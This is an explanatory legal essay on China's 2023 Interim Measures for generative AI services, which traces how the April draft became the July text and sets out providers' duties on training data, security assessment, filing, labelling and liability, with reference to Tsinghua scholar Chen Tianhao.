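# Chen Tianhao on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

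## Chen Tianhao and the rules he comments on

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) are China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting and issued the rules with six other government bodies in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and are still in force. They apply to services open to the public in mainland China, and include both duties for the companies behind those services and promises of state support for the industry.

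Chen Tianhao (陈天昊) is a scholar of administrative law at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Administrative law governs what public authorities may do and how people can challenge them. This makes it a natural field for studying the Interim Measures, in which a regulator gives orders to private companies under statutes that mostly predate generative AI.

### From administrative contracts to digital law

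Chen studied law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, did a year of master's study in Strasbourg, and earned a doctorate in public law from the University of Bordeaux in 2017. Tsinghua University lists him as a tenured associate professor in its School of Public Policy and Management, where he directs the Center for Law and Governance. He teaches public law to students of public administration and runs an undergraduate course on digital governance.

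Chen's first subject, administrative agreements, came out of his French training. An administrative agreement is a contract between a public authority and a private party, for instance to run a public service. French law treats these contracts as a separate class, in which the authority has powers that an ordinary party lacks, such as changing the terms in the public interest, and owes compensation in return. In 2016 Chen wrote in the *Revue française de droit administratif* about the French "genes" of China's law on these contracts. Between 2019 and 2022 he published articles in Chinese law journals on which contracts belong to the class, how they may be modified or ended, and how courts should hear disputes over them.

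He then began studying the courts themselves. With co-authors, he has written about China's intellectual property courts, the lawsuits that prosecutors bring against agencies in the public interest, and the system under which an agency's chief officials appear in court when someone sues it (*China Quarterly*, 2024). Digital law is his newest subject, and his work on it includes a 2023 article on the supervision of open finance data and a 2025 article on self-driving cars. He also helped draft versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Model AI Law, a scholars' proposal for a general Chinese AI statute. He now lists AI legislation and the governance of AI agents as research interests.

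Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance also publishes Chen's biography (Tsinghua University, *CHEN Tianhao*). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) named the institute among the think tanks whose ideas inform Chinese AI rulemaking. Nothing on record connects Chen with the drafting of the Interim Measures, and the institute's influence is not evidence that he took part.

### What he has said in public

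Chen does not appear to have published a commentary on the Interim Measures. Searches for his name in Chinese, English and French bring up no article, interview or talk by him on the subject, and the dated list of press work on his Tsinghua University profile does not include one.

The gap is a little surprising, since he was active in the press at the time. Seven of the nine entries on the list date from June to December 2023, when the government finished the rules, published them and put them into force. He wrote about public procurement and about cooperation between government and private capital, argued for administrative law built around public service, and talked to the Xinhua news agency about a campaign against telecom fraud. An essay in *Legal Weekly* that September, "The Scenery and Hidden Worries of a Digital Utopia", sounds more relevant, but the list includes only its title.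 The list may also be incomplete, since it comes from a university profile.

The closest comments on record are two interviews about ethics review, in which a committee examines a research project before it begins. In June 2023 Chen spoke to *Caixin Weekly* for a cover story on setting rules for such reviews. On 11 November 2023 he explained the finished rules to *Legal Daily*, in an article headed "Scientific and Technological Activities Should Adhere to Moral and Ethical Principles". His profile has only one line on each interview. According to those lines, he discussed with *Caixin Weekly* how to improve the framework for carrying out reviews on the basis of "responsible innovation", and he interpreted the rules for *Legal Daily*.

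Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023), an English report from that July, opens with the scandal over the first gene-edited babies in late 2018. A draft of the rules was in circulation when Chen gave the June interview. The draft, which CSET published in translation as *(Trial) Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Reviews* (2023), required universities, companies and government laboratories to set up ethics panels. It counted highly autonomous decision-making systems among the sensitive subjects, alongside human subjects and laboratory animals. Ten bodies signed the final version on 7 September 2023 and published it on 8 October, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's official notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). It took effect on 1 December, as Li (2023) reported in *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D*.

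Article 1 of the Ministry of Science and Technology's final *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) lists "responsible innovation" as one of the measures' aims, so we can infer little from the phrase on Chen's profile about what he himself would add. Article 3 calls for promoting innovation and guarding against risk at the same time. Article 4 requires organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI to have an ethics committee if their research touches sensitive areas.

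Chen's 2023 interviews deal largely with matters that the Interim Measures don't cover, so it would be wrong to present them as his view of the chatbot rules. Ethics review applies to research, whether or not a product ever reaches the public, while Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The two sets of rules do have some things in common. Both pair innovation with risk prevention, since Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives development and security equal weight, and both rest partly on the Science and Technology Progress Law. The government has since made ethics rules specifically for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) dates them to 3 April 2026 and reports that ten agencies again signed.

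### From ChatGPT to the July text

China was already regulating algorithms when ChatGPT appeared. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which select and rank what users see in an app, took effect on 1 March 2022. Its rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made or AI-altered media such as face swaps and cloned voices, followed on 10 January 2023 (both dates from Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026). The recommendation rules let users switch off personalised recommendations. They also introduced algorithm filing, a registration with the CAC for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", the official phrase for services that could sway or organise large numbers of people. According to the law firm Han Kun (2024), the deep synthesis rules extend the filing duty and require prominent labels on generated content and a mechanism for refuting rumours.

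Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label images and video under the deep synthesis rules, and Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to file under the recommendation rules. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or person that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users after five days and more than 100 million in under two months, according to *超越 ChatGPT* (Chen Yongwei, 2023). The deep synthesis rules came into force about six weeks after the release, and few of their drafters can have had ChatGPT in mind. Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, cites press reports from February 2023 that Chinese technology companies had been told not to offer ChatGPT to their users.

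The CAC released its own draft for comment on 11 April 2023, with a deadline of 10 May, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's note *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023). On 28 April, during the comment period, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed the subject. The official answers to reporters on the finished rules, reposted as Fushun Municipal Government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, list the reasons for making them. They first cite Xi Jinping's call at a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation, and take care to prevent risks. They then cite false information, violations of personal data rights, data security and bias, and lastly the need to carry out existing statutes.

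The leadership meeting of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the text on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed, according to the promulgation order printed with the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The order is dated 10 July, seven weeks later, and the text became public on 13 July. The order also records the consent of the six other bodies but gives no dates for it, so it doesn't show how much of the rewriting the CAC did alone in May and how much the others obtained in June. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, called the text "substantially revised", and Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, described an abrupt turn from a heavily controlling draft towards rules more considerate of innovation.

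The other six signatories were the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles state economic planning; the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security; and the National Radio and Television Administration. Four bodies had issued the recommendation rules and three the deep synthesis rules, and the new signatories included bodies responsible for growth and research. The Carnegie Endowment thought in July 2023 that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, the area the CAC knows best. The list of signatories fits that view, though the CAC's director still signed first. Article 16 also names the press and publication regulator, which did not sign, as an eighth authority supervising the industry.

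### What a departmental rule can and cannot do

In Chinese law, the Interim Measures are a departmental rule (部门规章), a binding rule made by ministries and agencies. Departmental rules rank below laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, and below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Association Henri Capitant's *Rapport chinois* (2025), a Chinese national report written for a French-speaking legal conference, translates the category as *arrêté*, a ministerial order. It also notes that no Chinese statute defines AI, so definitions like the one in Article 22 exist only at these lower levels. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) likewise describe the whole field as having many lower-tier rules but no first-tier law made for AI.

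Rank matters because the Legislation Law sets out who may make which rules. A departmental rule must carry out what a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, already provides. Without that basis, a ministry may not use a rule to reduce the rights of citizens and companies, add to their duties or expand its own powers. When a matter falls under several departments, they must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or make a rule jointly. This is partly why seven departments issued the Interim Measures together.

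Article 1 bases the Measures on four statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. A side-by-side comparison by Cai (2023), *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, shows that the April draft named only the first three. Some duties are easy to trace to one of these statutes. Article 7, for example, requires consent or another legal ground before a company trains a model on personal information, which the Personal Information Protection Law already requires. It is harder to say which of the four statutes supports Article 8, which requires written instructions and training for the workers who label training data. Article 1 also refers to other laws and regulations, which gives the drafters some room to rely on laws it does not name.

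The Interim Measures' low rank matters most for penalties. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule with no higher law to draw on may create only warnings, circulated criticism (a formal public reprimand) and limited fines. Article 21 of the Measures therefore refers first to the penalties in the parent statutes. These can be severe, as the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or five per cent of a year's turnover. Where no statute applies, the authorities may warn, criticise and order correction, and in serious cases suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) noted that the draft had included its own fines, which the final text dropped.

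The power to suspend is legally the most doubtful part of this. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, an order to halt business is a penalty that a departmental rule may not create by itself. The regulator's best answer would be that a suspension under Article 21 is not a penalty, because it only stops a violation until the provider corrects it. An administrative lawyer could argue either position.

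A ministry also cannot create a licence by departmental rule, because the Administrative Licensing Law reserves that power mostly to laws and State Council instruments. Article 23 stays within this limit by requiring providers to obtain a licence only where a law or administrative regulation already requires one. Article 17 requires public-opinion services to undergo a security assessment, a check of the service's risks and safeguards, and to complete filing. Filing is formally a registration, but in practice it determines whether a public chatbot may launch, so it looks much like a licence, which the CAC had no power to create.

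The Measures' low legal rank can also help a company that takes a regulator to court. Chinese judges decide administrative cases on the basis of laws and regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, and they can decline to apply a rule that conflicts with higher law.

### What "interim" means

The rules are fully binding despite the word "interim" (暂行), and they have no end date, since Article 24 gives only the day they start. The regulator uses the word to tell companies that it expects to revise the text as it learns. The word was added in July, as the April draft was called just "Measures". Chambers still lists the Interim Measures among China's main AI rules in 2026, so the provisional text has lasted more than three years.

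The label has become fairly common. The April 2026 rules on human-like AI services, discussed in a post under the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Regulation of AI*, also carry it, and the ethics review measures that Chen explained to *Legal Daily* are similarly labelled "trial". Provisional rules suit what Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the "small-incision" approach, in which regulators issue a narrow rule for each technology or risk as it comes up.

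"Interim" can also mean that the rules apply only until a statute replaces them. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong review, lends this reading some support by treating it as settled that China will go ahead with drafting AI legislation. The National People's Congress has not yet passed such a law, and public chatbots in China still operate under a ministerial rule of twenty-four articles.

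## What changed between the April draft and the July text

The Cyberspace Administration of China's April draft had twenty-one articles, and the final text has twenty-four. The final text keeps most of the draft's duties but makes many of them lighter, and it adds several articles promising state support for the industry. Because no commentary by Chen was available, the interpretations here come from other scholars and practising lawyers.

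| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: those who "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public in China | Art. 2: services to the public; exempts development and use that do not serve the public |
| Output | Art. 4(4): must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4(5): "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Art. 7(4): provider must be able to "guarantee" truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7(4): "effective measures" to raise quality and strengthen the same four properties |
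| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: all public services, before launch | Art. 17: public-opinion services only |
| Bad output | Art. 15: prevent a repeat "within three months" | Art. 14: stop, remove, retrain and report; no deadline |
| User identity | Art. 9: users must give real identity information | No such clause; Art. 9 requires a service agreement |
| Penalties where no statute applies | Art. 20: warning, suspension or termination, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: warning or suspension; no fine |

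### Who the rules cover

In April it was unclear whether the draft applied to research. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a Stanford forum on the draft, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner pointed out that Article 2 mentioned research and development, but every later article dealt with providers of products and services. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, attributed the confusion to a misleading translation. They read service to the public as a further condition for the draft to apply, so on their reading research alone was never covered.

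The July text settles the point by dropping the word "develop" from the opening clause and exempting organisations that do not offer the technology to the public. If Sun and Zeng read the draft correctly, this was more of a clarification than a concession for research. In-house use is different, because Sun and Zeng had asked whether the draft covered a service licensed to a single company for its own use, and the new clause excludes most such cases. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, say this eased the worries of many businesses that wanted to use generative AI to improve their own efficiency.

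But neither text defines "the public". Sun and Zeng also asked about products customised for individual clients and open-source models that anyone can download, and Article 2 still gives no clear answer on either. The exemption leaves some model development regulated. Articles 7 and 8 cover training data and data labelling, so a company building a model for a public chatbot has to consider them long before launch. Kawashima concludes that the regulators kept control of the development stage but eased some of its duties.

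### From guarantees to "effective measures"

A language model predicts likely words from patterns in its training data and sometimes states falsehoods fluently, which is known as hallucination. The April draft required output to be "true and accurate" and made no allowance for this. Kimball Chen, a student editor who took part in the DigiChina forum, objected that models learn patterns rather than truth, and that the draft did not explain whether an incomplete answer counts as true. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment added that the requirement makes sense for text but not for AI-generated images. Kawashima notes that, read strictly, the draft would have barred providers from launching any model that hallucinated at all.

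Article 4(5) of the July text requires "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. That answers Sheehan's point about images, and Kawashima takes it to mean that regulators will tolerate some hallucination. A regulator now has to find fault with the provider's precautions, whereas under the draft a single false answer could amount to a breach. Article 4(1) still forbids "false and harmful information" whatever the precautions, but this is narrower than the draft's ban on all false information.

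The duty on training data softened in the same way. Toner had expected the draft version to do serious damage by making it hard for Chinese developers to assemble the enormous datasets they needed to keep up with foreign competitors. Nobody can vouch for the truth of text collected from across the internet. Sun and Zeng reported that Chinese companies and lawyers were making much the same complaint and also mentioned synthetic data, which software produces.

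The rest of Article 7 is more mixed. The draft required training data to contain no content that infringes intellectual property. The July text instead forbids providers to infringe other people's rights, which leaves open whether training on a copyrighted book is infringement. The draft also made providers responsible for the lawful origin of their data, and the July text extends the lawful-source requirement to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. This addition matters most to smaller companies that don't train their own.

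### Assessment, retraining and identity checks

The April draft would have required every public generative AI service to undergo a CAC security assessment. According to Sun and Zeng, a group of seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting this requirement to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 of the July text does so.

Commentators disagree about how the assessment duty changed. Duan and colleagues say it was narrowed, Kawashima lists it as carried over from the draft, and Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* describes it as tightened. The wording supports Duan and colleagues. The duty covered every provider under the draft and now covers only some, so it is difficult to see how it could be tighter. For example, the maker of a tool for retouching holiday photographs had to seek an assessment under the draft,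 but can now argue that the tool has no influence on public opinion. Kawashima's reading is nearly right for chatbots, though. The assessment rules date from 2018 and already apply to blogs and chat services, and it is hard to argue that a chatbot that will discuss any subject with anyone has no such influence.

Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, also noticed that Article 17 no longer requires providers to complete the assessment before launch. But the article refers to other state rules for the procedure, so a provider would be unwise to assume it may launch first.

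The draft required providers to filter any output that failed to meet the Measures and, within three months, stop the model from producing it again through further training or other means. Nobody can be sure that a model won't repeat an output, because it may respond differently to a slightly different question. Article 14 keeps the retraining but drops the deadline, and it applies only to illegal content. Duan and colleagues count these changes as relief, but they don't mention that providers must now report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not require.

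The rules on misbehaving users changed in a similar way. The draft required providers to suspend or cut off users who violated the law, business ethics or social morality, and its examples included online hype and spam. The July text covers only illegal activity and allows milder responses, such as warning users or limiting functions. But it also requires providers to keep records of what these users did and report them.

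The identity clause deleted from the April draft only applied the Cybersecurity Law, and Kawashima points out that the law's own identity requirement still binds network operators. Duan and colleagues likewise warn that some services may still have to check identities. Jia and Wang were therefore too hopeful when they welcomed the deletion as a major step for privacy and thought that users could now technically remain anonymous.

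The July text also relaxed other clauses on users. Providers must guard against over-reliance and addiction only among minors, whereas the draft covered all users. The draft banned providers from profiling users based on their input and from sharing that input with anyone else. The final version drops the profiling ban and forbids only "unlawful" sharing, which Duan and colleagues expect to give companies more room to improve their models with user input. The July text also adds a ban on collecting personal information that providers don't need.

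Deleting the fines was the least important of the cuts. The maximum of 100,000 yuan was small for a large technology company, and the far larger fines in the parent statutes still apply. Companies gained more from the removal of regulators' power to terminate a service, although regulators can still suspend one.

### What the July text added

Article 3 is new. Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* translates its main principle as "attaching equal importance to development and security". The article also commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎), the official phrase for giving a new industry room to grow while watching its risks. It further commits the state to regulation by category and level. Duan and colleagues suspect that the idea of levels came from the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorted systems by risk, but the Measures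 contain no such ranking. Article 16 leaves the ministries to write rules for different categories and levels, and requires them to find methods of supervision that suit innovation.

The July text has two articles on promotion, Articles 5 and 6, where the draft had one. The draft's article supported home-grown innovation in basic technology and encouraged companies to give priority to "secure and trustworthy" software and data. Kawashima explains that such phrases usually mean a preference for Chinese products. The July text adds chips to the list but drops the word "priority". It also encourages the use of generative AI across the economy and promises shared computing power, platforms for public training data and the orderly opening of government data. Duan and colleagues connect these promises with American limits on China's access to advanced chips. They also point to a Beijing city plan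 from May 2023 that already offered companies help with computing power and data.

The two halves of the "equal" principle differ in legal force. Articles 5 and 6 use the verbs "encourage", "support" and "promote", but set no budget or deadline and make no particular office responsible. Providers that neglect their duties face penalties under Article 21, whereas an agency that never opens its data faces no penalty, and a company would have little to sue over. Article 3 probably still matters as a statement of policy, because officials take direction from such formulas and a company can cite it to them.

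The additions also include one concrete protection. Article 19 obliges officials and assessors to keep the trade secrets they learn during assessments and inspections.

### Political content

The clauses on political content hardly softened. The draft required output to "reflect" the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve, which includes patriotism, harmony, freedom and democracy. The July text requires those who provide and use generative AI to "uphold" them. The mention of use is new, so the political rules now bind users as well as providers.

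Both versions ban content that advocates overthrowing the socialist system, splitting the country, terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as violent and pornographic content. The draft also banned content that might disturb "economic order and social order". The July text drops that phrase but adds a ban on content that harms national security and interests, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. Kawashima finds the new list more predictable because it ends with content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. This is some improvement, though a developer would still struggle to build a filter for content that "damages the country's image".

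Little of this was new in April either. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told the DigiChina forum that the CAC had issued very similar lists for all kinds of online content since gaining authority over the field in 2014.

Responsibility for output also stayed with the provider. The draft treated providers, including companies that offer a model to other businesses through a programming interface, as the producers of whatever their systems generate. Toner had wondered whether this would last, since it makes the original developer liable for its customers' choices. Articles 9 and 22 kept the rule, although Article 9 now ties the responsibility to existing law. Article 20, which is stricter than anything in the draft, directs the CAC to have technical measures taken against foreign services that reach users in China and break the rules. Duan and colleagues expect these measures to include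 blocking.

### Why the text changed

The official answers to reporters, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with the rules, do not mention the April draft or the public comments. They cite the Politburo's 28 April statement on general AI as a reason for having the Measures, but not for any particular change from the draft.

Kawashima records that at a Renmin University conference in Beijing, about two weeks after the April draft appeared, Baidu's vice-president Wu Mengyi argued that the draft's accuracy duty conflicted with the way generative AI works. She wanted regulators to focus at first on illegal uses. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, similarly objected to blanket demands for truthful data and output. Her affiliation matters because that ministry later signed the final text. China Policy's *juggling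 inhibition and incentive in AI* reports that many experts sent in suggestions.

The July text included many of the changes these critics had asked for. Duan and colleagues state that the revisions followed public feedback, and they are probably right. The revisions match the critics' requests most closely on the accuracy duty and the security assessment. But Duan and colleagues cite no official record of which comments the CAC accepted, and some of the same objections may have come from inside the government.

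Kawashima puts more weight on the government itself. He presumes that other departments, as well as AI developers, pushed back hard against a draft that came from officials in charge of managing public opinion. He also thinks the Politburo statement was very probably made with the draft in mind, and notes that it mentions development and innovation before risk. He thinks the six added signatures and the clause in Article 16 preserving each department's authority lend the theory some support. They do, but one would also expect them if the CAC had simply needed other ministries' help to keep promises about chips and computing power. Kawashima also suggests that the army may have sided with the promoters of innovation because of AI's military uses, but this is only a guess.

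The order of the signatures is weaker evidence, because it may only reflect protocol. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* says the order shows a clear emphasis on innovation, since the planning commission and the science ministry come before the ministries of industry and public security. But the State Council normally lists its departments in that order.

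Economic policy was moving in the same direction. Kawashima compares the revision with China's treatment of its large internet platforms. Until 2020, "inclusive and prudent" regulation meant in practice that antitrust officials mostly left them alone. The party then turned to curbing the "disorderly expansion of capital", and turned back to growth in 2022, after stock prices had fallen and the zero-Covid policy had hurt the economy. Jia and Wang note that Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies on 12 July 2023, the day before the Measures came out, and expressed warm support for them. The CAC had approved the text in May, so the meeting cannot explain the wording, but it does show that the softer rules suited the government's wider aims that summer. Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, went further, arguing that the government was actively trying to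 bolster the industry.

### How much discretion remains

The softer wording does not necessarily weaken the regulator. The Measures do not define "effective measures", so the authorities decide whether a provider has done enough. They also decide which services can sway public opinion. Kawashima thinks the final text leaves ample room for control through the security assessment, the socialist values clause, the responsibility for content and the rules on data sources and labelling. Article 7 widens that room slightly, since the draft made training data subject to further requirements from the CAC and the July text adds those of other competent departments.

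Kawashima also sees the inspection powers in Article 19 as lighter than those in Article 17 of the draft, because a duty to submit information became a duty to explain. Duan and colleagues count it as relief that providers no longer have to supply information that might affect users' trust and choices. The public may well learn less under the July text, but the regulator does not, because providers must still explain to the authorities on request where their training data came from, how much there is, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. They must also provide "necessary" technical and data support, which the draft did not mention.

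The objection fails where the revision removed a requirement altogether. An agency can't punish a company under the Measures for an internal tool by stretching the word "effective", because Article 2 excludes such tools. Nor can it enforce a three-month limit that no longer exists, or demand a security assessment of a service that plainly has no influence on public opinion. Even under the accuracy duty, a provider can defend itself with records of its testing and filtering, whereas under the draft it would have had to defend the false answer itself.

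For the public chatbots that most concern the CAC, the objection is largely right. Their makers are still responsible for political content and can still be barred from operating while they correct a fault. Article 3 provides for inclusive and prudent treatment, but the same formula applied to platform companies before 2020, and it did not protect Alibaba, Tencent or Meituan from the antitrust campaign of 2021.

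## What a provider must do

A company in China that trains its own language model and opens a chatbot to the public is a provider under Article 22 of the Interim Measures. Its duties start with the training data. If only its own staff used the model, the exemption for in-house use would free it from all of these duties.

The Measures contain little detail, and most of what a provider must do is set out in a national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (GB/T 45654-2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. But its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, and in practice a provider can't open its chatbot without filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard. Tsinghua University did too, though Chen Tianhao is not listed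 among the individual drafters.

The CAC and its local offices lead supervision, and other ministries oversee their own fields. Breaching any duty in the Measures can lead to the penalties under Article 21, and some breaches carry further risks.

### Training data and the people who label it

Article 7 applies as soon as the company trains or fine-tunes a model for its service. The training data and any base model must come from lawful sources. The security standard requires the company to document this with a licence for each open dataset, a contract for bought data and a log for anything it collected itself. The company may not collect web pages whose owners have refused automated collection.

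The company must also sample each source, such as a website or a supplier's dataset, and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. It must repeat the check after collecting the data. "Illegal or harmful" covers 29 risks, including subversion, regional discrimination, leaked trade secrets and damage to someone's reputation. The standard allows foreign data in a "reasonable" mix with Chinese data but sets no ratio.

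For intellectual property, the company needs a written policy, a named person in charge and a channel for complaints. These don't protect it from a copyright owner's lawsuit. The consent rule for personal information is stricter for sensitive data, which generally requires separate consent. Mistakes with personal information could be the most expensive, because the Personal Information Protection Law allows large fines. A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers collecting, preparing and using training data.

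Article 8 applies if the company labels data while developing the model, for instance by having workers mark which of two answers is better. The company must write labelling instructions, train the workers, and check samples of their work. Under the security standard, workers must pass an exam before they start, and nobody may review a task they labelled themselves. Labels that teach the model a skill need only spot checks, but a reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model's answers safer. A companion standard, GB/T 45674-2025, deals specifically with labelling.

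### Testing the model

Because the chatbot likely counts as a public-opinion service, it needs a security assessment under Article 17. The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire an evaluator. Under the standard's reference method, the company first compiles at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. It updates the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. The questions cover 31 risks: the 29 that apply to training data, plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

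A provider also needs 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set covers China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing all political questions.

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% clean |
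| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% clean |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter in the finished product removes bad answers. A model can fail 100 questions in 1,000 and still pass. Near the mark, the result depends partly on chance. On a single test of 1,000 random questions, a model whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent would pass only about half the time, while one at 92 per cent would pass about 99 times in 100.

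A bigger weakness is that the company writes the questions. A score of 90 per cent on easy questions proves little, and the standard has no measure of difficulty beyond the list of risks. However, regulators can use their own questions, so a company that writes an easy test may still face a harder one later.

The company must also reassess the model after every important update. A note accompanying CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation of the standard, questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. This doubt seems most justified for the repeat assessments, because the company organises them itself.

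### Filing, and whether it is a licence

The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing at national level. If the company had built its chatbot on another firm's filed model through a programming interface, it would only have had to register with the local office. Selling access to a model doesn't exempt a company from filing. Han Kun's overview of April 2026 notes that the deep synthesis rules require algorithm filing from companies that supply the technology behind public-opinion services as well as from those that run them. Once the chatbot launches, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

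By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. September and October added 224 registrations and 133 filings, including three services that run on phones and one designed for human-like interaction. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, so registrations more than doubled in ten months. Foreign brands are also in the system. One of the related headlines beside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) is about Apple's AI service completing filing for tablets and laptops.

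Defenders of the system stress that filing is only registration. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023) quotes Yin Ximing, who teaches innovation management at Beijing Institute of Technology, as arguing that registration leaves companies free to innovate as long as they uphold trust and safety. He sees it as a move towards a government that serves business. The science ministry's newspaper published the article two weeks after the rules took effect. The ministry had signed the rules, so a favourable account was to be expected.

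The written rules partly support Yin. Under the recommendation rules, a provider files within ten working days after its service starts, as is normal for a registration. But the provider of a public chatbot has to wait for its filing to go through before launching, as it would for a licence.

The Administrative Licensing Law entitles licence applicants to a decision within a time limit and written reasons for a refusal. Because this procedure is called a filing, companies can't easily claim either. The large number of filings suggests that approval is fairly common, but the CAC's notice lists only successes, so outsiders can't work out how many applicants failed or gave up.

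A company that launches without filing risks suspension under Article 21. The recommendation rules also allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct the omission. For most companies, a delayed launch probably matters more than the fine.

### Duties to users

When users register, the company must sign a service agreement with them that sets out both sides' rights and duties (Article 9). It must also say publicly which people, occasions and uses the chatbot is meant for (Article 10). Zou and Zhang point out in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the Measures give users no way to appeal if the company cuts them off for supposedly breaking the rules.

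If minors use the chatbot, Article 10 requires the company to take effective measures to prevent them from relying on it too much or becoming addicted. Under the security standard, the company must let parents set limits, such as on time spent, and may not sell children paid services beyond their legal capacity. If the chatbot is unsuitable for minors, the company must prevent them from using it. T/CSAC 023-2025, an industry guideline, gives further advice on children's services.

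Article 11 covers what users type. It limits what the company may collect and share, and forbids unlawful storage of inputs that identify a user. The company must also respond to users who ask to see, correct or delete their data. If the company wants to train on conversations, the standard requires a record of the user's authorisation and an easy way to opt out, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. The standard doesn't specify whether a clause in the service agreement is enough authorisation, and companies have an obvious incentive to assume it is.

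The company must also give the public a convenient way to complain, publish its complaint procedure and response time, and tell complainants the result (Article 15). It chooses its own response time, but assessors check its records against that time. Users can also complain directly to the authorities (Article 18).

### Labels on generated content

Since 1 September 2025, separate labelling measures (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法) and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, have governed how companies apply the labels that Article 12 requires.

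Explicit labels are visible or audible. A chatbot can put a notice in its text or in the interface around it, a picture carries a visible mark, and an audio clip includes a spoken or rhythmic signal. Implicit labels are stored in a file's metadata, the hidden information attached to it, and record the content's AI origin, its provider and a reference number. The provider may give a user a copy without the explicit label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

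The hidden label is meant for other companies. When someone uploads the picture to a social network, the network must check the metadata and tell viewers that AI made the picture. The rules forbid malicious removal of labels, but a screenshot doesn't copy the metadata. The network then has to rely on the user's declaration or on signs of AI generation that it can detect.

The CAC shares enforcement with the industry ministry, the police and the broadcasting regulator. The labelling measures refer to existing laws and rules for penalties.

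### Responsibility as the producer

Under Chinese law, someone who posts a false and damaging story about a neighbour on a forum is normally directly responsible for it. The forum is liable only if it knew or should have known about the post and failed to act. Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives a chatbot company the responsibility of a content producer, so if its chatbot writes the story, regulators can treat the company much as they would an author.

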